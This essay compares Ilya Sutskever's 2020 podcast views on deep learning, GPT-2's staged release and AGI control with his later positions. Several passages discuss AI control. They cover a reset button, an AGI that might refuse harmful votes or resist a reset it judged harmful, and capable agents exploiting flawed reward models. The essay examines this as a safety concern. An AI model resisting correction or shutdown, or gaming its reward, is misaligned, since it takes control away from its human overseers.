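# Ilya Sutskever on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, compared with his later views

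## January 2020: deep learning, larger networks and the route to AGI

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who helped start the current era of artificial intelligence. He wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. The network's results persuaded many computer scientists that neural networks work. He later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In 2023 he voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). SSI's founding plan was a "straight shot" at safe superintelligence (safe AI far more capable than people), without releasing any products first.

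Episode 94 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*, records his views from before most of this happened. It came out on 8 May 2020, but Fridman says in his introduction that they recorded it before the pandemic, and Sutskever at one point mentions "our systems of January 2020". OpenAI had not yet published GPT-3, so when Sutskever talks about a large language model he means GPT-2, which is tiny by the standards of 2026.

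### Some basic concepts

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by adjustable numbers called parameters, and passes on a result. To train a network, researchers choose a cost function, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Backpropagation works backward through the layers to compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the cost, and the training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower it. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. Sutskever called the cost function "the big idea", and he thought it unlikely that anything dramatically different from backpropagation would come along.

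Generalization is how well a model applies what it has learned to cases unlike its training data. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power ("compute") while keeping much the same method. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In self-play, copies of a system generate their own practice material by competing with each other. Sutskever used "value function" in 2020 to mean a learned objective that an AI pursues, and in 2025 to mean a running estimate of how well a task is going. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do or learn the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

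### Data, compute and conviction

Sutskever dates his confidence in large networks to 2010, when the researcher James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch with a new optimization method. A person can recognize an object in a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. Sutskever reasoned that about ten steps of neural processing must therefore be enough for recognition, and that a ten-layer network has ten steps. He concluded that if such a network were trained on enough labelled images, "it must succeed".

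The weak point is the assumption that an artificial neuron is enough like a real one. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he decided to assume so "and roll with it". He worried more about having enough compute. Krizhevsky solved that problem by writing very fast code for training image networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which led to AlexNet.

His general account of why deep learning took off is similar. The ideas were all there, but the field lacked large amounts of labelled data and compute, and the conviction that combining them with existing methods would work. Neural networks "really did not work on anything", he says, and it was rational to doubt them until they did well on hard benchmarks such as ImageNet, the image collection that made AlexNet famous. After that, people in the field predicted a peak every year, but the method kept improving, so he concludes that "we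 are still massively underestimating deep learning". This is an extrapolation from about ten years of results, and he does not claim it is more than that. He says that theory in machine learning falls somewhere between biology, where good predictions are rare, and physics, where they are very precise.

Sutskever comes closest to explaining why large networks generalize when he talks about compression. He says one can prove both that the shortest program that outputs a body of data would give the best possible predictions from it, and that no finite amount of computing will find that program. Neural networks are the next best thing that works in practice, because training finds a circuit that fits the data. He used to describe this as a search for small circuits, but by 2020 he had corrected himself and spoke of a large circuit "whose weights contain a small amount of information".

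### From syntax to meaning

Sutskever had a more specific argument for making language models larger. A model that has to predict the next word first learns surface patterns, such as that spaces separate groups of characters or that certain words come up often. With more capacity it learns spelling, and then syntax. Once it has mastered syntax, it can only improve further by learning the meaning of the text and the facts in it. A small model never gets that far because the easy patterns use up its capacity.

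His evidence was the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a 4,096-unit LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running internal state. One unit turned out to track whether a review was favourable. Using that unit alone, the researchers correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, against 92.88% with all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly happy or mostly angry reviews.

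In the interview, Sutskever also says that no neuron represented sentiment in an LSTM with 500 cells, but one did when there were 4,000. This comparison makes the result an argument about size, but it is not in the 2017 paper. Radford and colleagues trained smaller models to choose a design, and compared them on how well they predicted text. The evidence here for the effect of size, which is what matters for scaling, is therefore Sutskever's recollection.

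Sentiment is also a fairly easy kind of meaning to capture. On the same film reviews, a method that counts short runs of words reached 91.87%, less than half a percentage point below the neuron. The network did less well on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses it scored 95.22%, slightly below a simple classifier that uses word sequences (95.64%), and it was poor at judging how closely two picture captions agree in meaning. Radford and colleagues blamed much of this on the narrow training text, and they left open why the sentiment unit appears in such a clean form. The experiment does show that prediction alone, without labels, can produce a feature that is not syntactic. This fits Sutskever's position in 2020, when he claimed only "partial semantic understanding" for language models.

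GPT-2 took the same approach much further with a newer design, the transformer. Sutskever gives three reasons for the transformer's success. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh which parts of the text matter for the next prediction. It runs very fast on GPUs. It is also not recurrent (it does not pass a state along from word to word as an LSTM does), which makes it shallower and easier to train. He insists that the combination made the difference, since attention had existed for some years.

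GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Sutskever says it learned from "about 40 billion tokens" of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He seems to have misspoken, because OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 gives the size of the collection as 40 gigabytes. A token is a word or part of a word and takes up roughly four bytes in English, so the true figure is probably closer to 10 billion. OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with the smallest version.

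Sutskever had expected a big language model to write well, but he still found the result stunning. When Fridman asked whether bigger models would keep giving better results in language, he answered "Probably." He agreed that seeing what larger versions could do was one direction, but he was more curious about models that could decide which data to accept and which to reject. GPT-2 had to memorize all the random facts on the internet, he said, whereas people are very selective about what they learn.

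### Double descent

Classical statistics gave a reason to distrust very large networks. A model with more parameters than data points can overfit, which means it fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and should then do badly on new data. Yet larger networks kept doing better. "Deep Double Descent", a December 2019 paper that Sutskever co-wrote, describes a pattern that partly reconciles the theory with these results.

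When a network is slowly enlarged while its training data stays fixed, its performance on new data first improves quickly, then gets worse, and is worst at exactly the size where the network first reaches zero error on its training data. Beyond that size, performance improves again. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues had shown this for "pretty much all practical deep learning systems".

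To explain it, he pretends that everything is linear. When data points far outnumber parameters, the data determine the model and a little noise hardly changes it. When parameters far outnumber data points, many settings fit the data perfectly, and the usual training procedure ends up close to the one with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest parameters overall). That solution is also insensitive to small changes in the data. When the two numbers are equal, each data set corresponds to exactly one model, so any noise in the data directly changes the model.

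Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out a linear case exactly. Take n data points with normally distributed inputs and noise of variance 1, and fit a linear model with p parameters. The variance part of the test error, which comes from fitting noise, is p/(n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2. In between it is infinite. For 100 data points this gives:

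| Parameters (p) | Variance part of test error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49, about 1 |
| 90 | 90/9 = 10 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite |
| 110 | 100/9, about 11 |
| 200 | 100/99, about 1 |

These numbers leave out bias, the error from signal the model misses. At 200 parameters the variance has only fallen back to its level at 50, so whether the larger model is better depends on bias. The smallest-norm solution misses, on average, half the strength of the signal in those 200 parameters, because 100 data points cannot determine all of them. The small model also has bias, from any features it leaves out.

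Whether a small or a large model is best can depend on the order in which features are added. Belkin and colleagues plot a case with 40 data points and 100 weak features added in random order, where the signal has strength 1 and the noise has variance 1/25. By their formula, the total test error is 1.04 with no features, about 26 with 38 features and about 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. But if the modeller knows which features matter most and adds those first, the best model has no more parameters than there are data points, as in the classical theory.

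Double descent thus removes an objection to large networks but does not give a general reason to prefer them. It is even less relevant to language models. Sutskever stresses that the bump almost disappears with early stopping, which means ending training when results on held-out data start to get worse. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect generally does not appear in the main studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that training practices such as early stopping may be why.

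### What else AGI would take

Sutskever said in this interview that many breakthroughs would not need huge compute, and he did not claim that scale would be enough. When Fridman asked whether one person with one GPU could make most of the breakthroughs of the next thirty years, he thought it "pretty unlikely", because the work had grown to include ideas, data systems and the programming of whole clusters, and few people were world class at all of it. But he still saw "lots of room for very important work" by small groups and individuals. He said huge compute was for building systems that actually do things.

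On AGI itself he began with "I can't be sure". His recipe was deep learning "plus maybe another small idea", which a minute later had become deep learning "plus some ideas". The one he named was self-play. He liked it because it produces surprises that are also useful. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota, its hide-and-seek agents and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero had all come up with solutions that their makers did not expect, and he regarded this as an important part of AGI that the systems of 2020 did not routinely show. (He later came to doubt both scaling and self-play.)

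Fridman objected that such results came from games and simulations. Sutskever replied with the example of a robot hand that OpenAI had trained entirely in simulation to handle a Rubik's cube. The real hand kept working even when the researchers put a glove on it or prodded it with a stuffed giraffe, neither of which had been part of its training. This is good evidence that skills can carry over from simulation to the physical world, but not much evidence about self-play, since the hand did not learn by competing with copies of itself.

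### The argument from existence proof

Fridman asked whether neural networks could be made to reason, and Sutskever answered "Why not?" He pointed to AlphaZero, whose network plays Go better than 99.9% of people even without its usual search through future moves. When Fridman said that Go is a constrained environment, Sutskever offered human beings as a second existence proof.

The argument is that people reason, that a brain is a network of neurons, and that artificial networks are like brains in the respects that matter, so some artificial network can reason. This is a decent answer to anyone who thinks neural networks are the wrong sort of thing to reason, but it leaves open whether anyone can find the right network. Sutskever's own remark about shortest programs shows the difficulty, since the ideal program exists but nobody can compute it. He also says that being able to train a network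 is the one requirement the field cannot give up, and that a network trained on a task that does not require reasoning will not reason, because it will solve the task in the easiest way it can. Whether a network learns to reason therefore depends heavily on the choice of task and on training, and the human example is only weak evidence about those. He guessed that the networks to make the breakthrough could look very similar to those of 2020, maybe a little deeper or more recurrent.

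He applied the same argument to consciousness. Humans are conscious, he said, so if you believe that artificial networks are sufficiently similar to the brain, at least some artificial network should be conscious too. He called this the best answer he could give. The condition is much harder to assess here than it was for reasoning. A network is similar enough to a reasoner if it gets the same results, and people can check results. For consciousness, there is no agreement on whether the similarity that matters is in behaviour, internal organization or biological material. When Fridman suggested that the brain might hold something more complicated than artificial networks capture, Sutskever replied that in that case progress would at some point stop, which he thought unlikely. Continued progress is a fair test of abilities, but a system could presumably keep getting more able without being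 conscious.

### What would impress him, and where it stands

Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that progress in AI was confusing to judge, with one cool demo following another. He said he would be impressed by signs of reasoning, such as proving really hard theorems or writing really good code. If a system proves an unproven theorem, he said, "it's hard to argue you don't reason".

AI has passed the theorem test. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. That statement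 credits Alpöge and does not mention AI, but Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof was "found with Anthropic's Claude". Rubinstein also ran four checks of his own, which finished without an error. OpenAI had already announced a solution to another of mathematics' Millennium problems in September, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

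"Really good code" is a vaguer standard. A Lean proof is itself code, and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to check that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compile, which they do. The economist Jason Furman used the same tool for *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), in which he runs the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy. AI-written code therefore seems to meet the standard for correctness and professional usefulness. It is less clear whether the code is economical, because a shortened version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the first.

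Sutskever said he would also be impressed by a system that did a pedestrian task, such as translation, and never made a mistake that a human wouldn't make "under any circumstances". He guessed that much of the scepticism about deep learning came from errors that make no sense to people. Nobody could ever show that a system passes this test as he worded it, because a single strange error means failure and could follow any run of successes, however long. The test is therefore still open in December 2026. Requiring a low rate of such errors would be more useful.

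Sutskever's last test was dramatic economic impact, which he called "in some sense the next barrier" after GPT-2. He thought people would start to be impressed "once AI starts to really move the needle on the GDP". The evidence here is much thinner than for mathematics. Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them had reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to GDP. The effect is about 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included.

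Those are effects of investing in AI. Sutskever's examples in 2020, translation and self-driving, were of work that AI does, which would show up as productivity. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve largely agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), mostly finished in June, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

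## January 2020: releasing models, controlling AGI and holding power

About two months before the interview, OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, the language model whose writing had stunned Sutskever. The release took nine months because OpenAI worried about what people might do with the larger versions. Fridman asked Sutskever what he had learned from the release. His answers are about a decision OpenAI had just made, while his comments later in the interview about controlling AGI are much more speculative.

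### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published them one at a time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, give this timeline:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A blog post and a paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
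| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. It held back the larger versions, because they write more coherently, while it studied the smaller ones. It also hoped the delay would give other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what they read.

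OpenAI's staff looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. They found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This is decent evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

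OpenAI had better data on whether the text could fool people. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, then showed readers the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the largest model outperformed the 774-million one, but by less than the 774-million model outperformed the 355-million one. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but excused them because the story seemed plausible.

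These results supported releasing the largest model in November, since it added fairly little to what a propagandist could already do with the August model. But they also mean that most of the persuasive ability was public by August.

In tests where half the texts were genuine, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built from another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms on a website where only one text in a hundred is machine-written. If the detector were wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of text, then out of 10,000 texts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged texts would be genuine. An adversary can also make detection harder by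 training the model further on a narrow set of texts. When OpenAI's researchers trained it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of their simpler methods fell to 76%. They expected websites to rely more on other signals, such as how long a user takes to write something and how many accounts share an internet address.

OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute, who study terrorism and extremism, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. They found that it picked up the ideology of each fairly quickly. This showed one way the model could be misused, though OpenAI had not caught anyone doing it.

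OpenAI also checked for social bias by reading at least 100 outputs per prompt. GPT-2 tended, for example, to portray criminals as male and to associate "God" with Christianity. The two largest models did not differ significantly in gender, racial or religious bias. This partly supports the idea behind staged release, that studying a smaller model can help predict what a larger one will be like, although OpenAI called the work preliminary.

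### Arguments about the release

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, argued for releasing large text generators. They had built GROVER, a system similar to GPT-2 that writes fake news, and found that its largest version could recognize GROVER's own output with 92% accuracy. They reasoned that if generators make good detectors, defenders need access to them. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. Their results also weaken Zellers's argument, because RoBERTa, which is not a text generator, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Defenders do need samples of a generator's output, but OpenAI had published those in May, six months before the full model.

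Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of GPT-2 in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own but changed his mind after talking to researchers. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions. It also admitted that before February it had not known how quickly other labs would publish similar systems, and that it largely could not find out how far the replications had got. Withholding a model could delay similar ones by some months, but OpenAI could not know how many.

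Another problem is who gets to examine a model before its release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose the auditors. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners, for example, required them to send it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

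Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only through a hosted service. The model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

It is hard to say whether the staged release of GPT-2 worked. The lack of known misuse could be because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and OpenAI had no comparison that could show which explanation was right.

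### Sutskever's verdict

Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI was moving from childhood to maturity, and that its impact was large and growing. He therefore wanted developers to consider how a model might affect the world before publishing it, and to start doing so "a little bit too soon" rather than too late. He had thought it plausible, but not certain, that GPT-2 could make disinformation cheaper. Starting too soon is sensible if it does less harm than starting too late. Developers can still release a model they have delayed, but they can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

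Sutskever said that people had found lots of cool uses for the models, that OpenAI knew of no harmful ones, and that others had replicated similar systems. Fridman picked up on the words "that we know of", and he was right to, because the full model had been public for only about two months.

Sutskever agreed that staged release was "part of the answer" to what a developer should do with a powerful system, but he said little about the rest. When Fridman asked about a company that keeps a model to itself because it is useful for business, he replied that plenty of people already did so. He thought companies could discuss such models with each other and should build trust gradually, because they were all developing increasingly powerful technology and "we're all in it together". This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but he did not say what a company should do if a competitor refuses.

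Fridman then raised the possibility of a race that would push developers to stop sharing ideas. "I don't love this," Sutskever answered. He had been a pure academic for ten years and really liked sharing ideas. (Swell AI's *Transcript for #94*, which labels the speakers, confirms that the worry about a race was Fridman's and the reply was Sutskever's.)

### The 2016 email

Sutskever had been less favorable to openness four years earlier. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, he emailed his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. The argument was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

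He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology came nearer. He took OpenAI's name to mean that everybody would share in the benefits once AI existed, but thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* also quotes his parenthetical qualification that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

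OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the correspondence shows Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not always share its science. OpenAI obviously chose emails that helped its case, but this does not change what Sutskever wrote.

By the time of the interview, Sutskever had already accepted secrecy as a future policy for safety reasons, and had defended openness partly as a way to hire people. A listener in 2020 would have thought he saw secrecy only as an unwelcome result of competition. The email and the interview are still consistent, since someone can enjoy sharing ideas and expect to stop.

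The episode is therefore a poor baseline for his views on openness. His criticism of open-sourcing in 2023 largely continues a position he held in 2016, and comparing it only with the podcast makes his change of mind look bigger than it was. I trust the episode more on deep learning, where he had less reason to be diplomatic and had published much of what he said.

### AGI as chief executive

Fridman asked what Sutskever would do after creating an AGI and spending an evening talking to it. Sutskever described an ideal world in which humanity acts as the board of a company and the AGI as its chief executive. Cities and countries would each have an AGI to represent them, and it would carry out what their people voted for. He said this would in effect "take the democratic process to the next level".

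Fridman and Sutskever then briefly discuss how the board can always fire the chief executive, in effect by pressing a reset button and rerandomizing the parameters, which would erase everything the network had learned. It is not certain who says which line, but the most natural reading is that Fridman mentions firing the chief executive and Sutskever adds the reset button. Sutskever does not object to any of it, so it is fair to treat the power to dismiss the AGI as part of his view.

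An AGI that ran a country might be harder to remove than a company's chief executive. A board can fire a chief executive because banks, courts and employees will then stop following that person's orders, but the AGI might control many of the systems that people would need to reset it. Voters would also have to understand their AGI's actions well enough to know when to dismiss it, and the AGIs of two countries might receive incompatible instructions. Sutskever was answering a hypothetical question on the spot and did not discuss these problems.

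### An AGI that wants to be controlled

Fridman called it a beautiful vision, as long as people could press the button, and asked whether that would always be possible. Sutskever restated the question as whether humans would control the AI systems they build. He answered that it is "definitely possible" to build systems that will want their humans to control them.

An AGI that wants people to control it would not resist a reset, which helps with the difficulty about the button. But Fridman had asked whether control would always be possible, and Sutskever answered only that a controllable system can be built. His answer does not rule out someone also building an AGI that resists control.

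Sutskever supported this with an analogy to parents, who generally want to help their children and are excited to feed, dress and care for them. He believed "with high conviction" that people would be able to design an AGI that had a similarly deep drive to help humans flourish and would be delighted to fulfill it.

Parents show that a capable mind can care about the welfare of a much less capable one. They are weaker evidence that people can produce such a mind on purpose, since evolution produced parental care by favouring parents whose children survived, and an AGI would not have that history. Parents are also a strange example of wanting to be controlled, because a loving parent often overrules a small child for the child's own good.

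An AGI that wants humans to flourish and an AGI that wants humans to control it would mostly behave alike, but they could act differently when people vote for something harmful. The first might refuse, or resist a reset that it thought would hurt people, while the second would comply. Sutskever wanted both drives and did not say which should take priority, although his board analogy seems to require the second.

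He was also highly convinced only that it is possible to give an AGI these drives. He did not claim to know how, or that whoever built one first would do so.

### Learning an objective from human judgments

Sutskever offered one technical idea when Fridman asked about specific mechanisms for aligning AI values with human values. He treated it as a reinforcement learning question about how to get an agent to optimize a value function that is itself learned (researchers would more often call this a reward function). He said humans are like that because their reward function is internal.

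He suggested training a separate perception system, as objective as possible, to recognize and internalize human judgments on different situations. That system would then become the base value function of a more capable reinforcement learning system. He stressed that this was only an example.

Researchers had already built something close to this, called reward modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent in video games and simulated robotics, and asked which clip was better. The researchers trained a network, the reward model, to predict people's answers, and trained the agent to earn high scores from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asking people to choose the best of four passages.

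The reward model gives each clip a score r. It turns the scores of clips A and B into a probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training is meant to reduce the loss, which is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model scores A at 1 and B at 0, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer A. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chooses A, and 1.31 if they choose B, which the model gave a 27% chance.

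When a person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. If training could adjust the two scores directly, one step of size 1 would move A from 1 to 0.27 and B from 0 to 0.73, and the predicted chance that the person chooses B would rise from 27% to 61%. Training actually adjusts the network's parameters, so the scores of similar clips change too. The reward model can therefore score behaviour that no one has seen. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

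This is nearly Sutskever's sketch, except that he seems to have imagined training the judge first, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting judgments while the agent was learning. Their approach lets people correct the reward model when the agent discovers behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

The method has limits that matter for his larger claim. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If both clips show something harmful, the model learns from a person's choice which is less bad, but not that both are unacceptable. The reward model also learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet the people judging the summaries rated them highly, possibly because the judges relied on simple rules of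 thumb. In the Cornell experiments on fake news, readers often forgave inaccuracies in a plausible story, which suggests that a reward model trained on such readers would reward plausibility.

These problems get worse as the agent becomes more capable. A stronger learner is better at finding behaviour that the reward model overrates, and it can do things that people find hard to judge. Sutskever proposed putting the learned judgments inside a more capable system, so the proposal's success depends on how well those judgments generalize to situations unlike the ones people assessed. Reward modelling made his belief in controllable AI more concrete, but in January 2020 the evidence for reward modelling came from games, simulated robots and short texts.

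### Giving up power

Even if an AGI were perfectly controllable, it would still matter who controlled it. Fridman said that someone would have to relinquish power, as George Washington had, after the AGI was created and before the democratic board took over. He asked whether Sutskever could do so, given the money and control that an AGI would bring. Sutskever said that he would find it "trivial" to give up that power. He said the scenario sounded terrifying and that he would "absolutely not want to be in that position".

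He had already dealt with a version of this problem. In 2017, when the founders were planning a for-profit company, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI. OpenAI says it refused because giving him unilateral control of its technology would have gone against its mission. This is OpenAI's side of a legal dispute with Musk.

Sutskever also had doubts about Altman six years before he voted to remove him. On 20 September 2017, he and Brockman wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgments during the negotiations, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

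The emails make it more believable that Sutskever feared one person controlling an AGI. They are weak evidence that he would find it easy to give up such control himself, because objecting to someone else's power is easier than giving up your own. He had never held the kind of power Fridman was describing, and hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that they planned to keep it.

Sutskever's willingness alone would also not be enough. When Fridman asked whether most people in AI were like him, he said he did not know if most people are good, but that "when it really counts, people can be better than we think". In 2017 he had not been prepared to rely on this with Musk, and he had been unsure about Altman.

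## 2020 to 2023: from GPT-3 to the vote to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which Sutskever co-wrote, on 28 May 2020, less than three weeks after the podcast episode came out. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. From June, customers could use an application programming interface (API) to send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and pay for what it wrote back, but OpenAI did not let people download the model.

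The API removed one difficulty with staged release, which was that OpenAI could not recall a copy of GPT-2 once someone had downloaded it. With GPT-3, OpenAI could monitor how customers used the model and cut off anyone who misused it, but outside researchers could not examine its parameters. The API was also a business. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how OpenAI had arrived at a revenue forecast of a billion dollars for 2024, and Sutskever pointed to the growth of its products since GPT-3.

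### Openness in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size, design or training data. In The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked Sutskever why the company had changed its approach. "Flat out, we were wrong," he answered, as quoted in Fortune (2023). He said that open-sourcing AGI was a bad idea if it was going to be extremely potent, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

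In January 2020, Sutskever said "I don't love this" about the prospect of competition making developers secretive. By 2023 competition had made them secretive, and he defended the secrecy. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he gave competition as the main reason for keeping GPT-4's details secret. His argument about potent AGI was therefore mostly about future models.

"We were wrong" is also somewhat at odds with his 2016 email. In it, he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being and expected OpenAI to become less open later, which implies that OpenAI had not been wrong to share its early work. He may have been speaking for the company, or he may have come to think that it should have stopped sharing sooner.

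The blog post *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* argues that Sutskever had accidentally made a strong case against letting a for-profit company control AGI. If a technology is too dangerous for the public to have, it is presumably dangerous in a company's hands too. Secrecy reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it doesn't make the people who still have access trustworthy. Eight months later, Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman, who was one of those people.

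### How far next-word prediction can go

In 2020 Sutskever credited language models with only "partial semantic understanding". In 2023 Patel suggested to him that a model trained to predict human text could match people but not surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality behind the text, including the thoughts and feelings that make people act as they do. A network with that understanding, he said, could extrapolate what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists.

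This extends his 2020 argument that a large enough model must move on from syntax to meaning. The extrapolation is the weak part, because training corrects the network only when it mispredicts real text. The imaginary genius has written nothing, so training never corrects a bad guess about what such a person would think, and the network might produce an ordinary writer's idea of a genius instead. Sutskever said the method should work "to a pretty decent degree" but not indefinitely.

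Sutskever still did not think prediction was enough for AGI. He expected a later approach to combine older ideas but declined to name any, whereas in 2020 he had named self-play. He also expected training text to run out one day, although he called the situation in 2023 "still quite good".

His view of robotics had changed more. In 2020 he used OpenAI's robot hand as evidence that skills learned in simulation carry over to the physical world. OpenAI had since given up robotics, and he told Patel that the decision was right because even 100 robots would not produce much data. If simulation had worked as well as the hand suggested, the shortage of data from real robots would have mattered less.

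In 2020 he had called economic impact the next barrier for AI. When Patel asked him what percentage of GDP AI would account for by 2030, he could imagine either a huge share or a disappointingly small one. He thought a disappointment unlikely, but said that if it happened, the cause would be unreliability, because people would still have to double-check every answer. This is close to his 2020 complaint about mistakes that no human would make.

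### Aligning systems smarter than people

Sutskever told Patel that a mathematical definition of alignment was unlikely. He wanted to combine evidence from a model's behavior in ordinary tests, its behavior when other systems search hard for failures, and its internal workings. He thought the approach that finally succeeds would use a small, well-understood network to study a large one that nobody understands. Developers would need more confidence as models became more capable, and he wanted alignment to improve faster than capability.

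In 2020 Sutskever's one technical suggestion for alignment was to learn a reward function from human judgments. By 2023 OpenAI was training ChatGPT with such a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. But he now treated alignment as needing much more, and said it was "not guaranteed" that existing ways of understanding models would work on far more powerful ones. When Patel asked what result should win a billion-dollar alignment prize, he said he had been thinking about that question but had no criterion. He suggested waiting up to five years and then deciding which result had mattered most.

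On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made this uncertainty the focus of a new research programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Sutskever wrote with his colleague Jan Leike, announced a team that the two would lead. They wrote that nobody yet knew how to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI, that such an AI could cause human extinction, and that it might arrive within the decade. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

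This is compatible with his "high conviction" in 2020, which was only that an AGI devoted to human flourishing is possible. He and Leike still called the problem tractable. But a listener to the podcast would not have guessed that he thought nobody yet knew how to solve it and that time was short.

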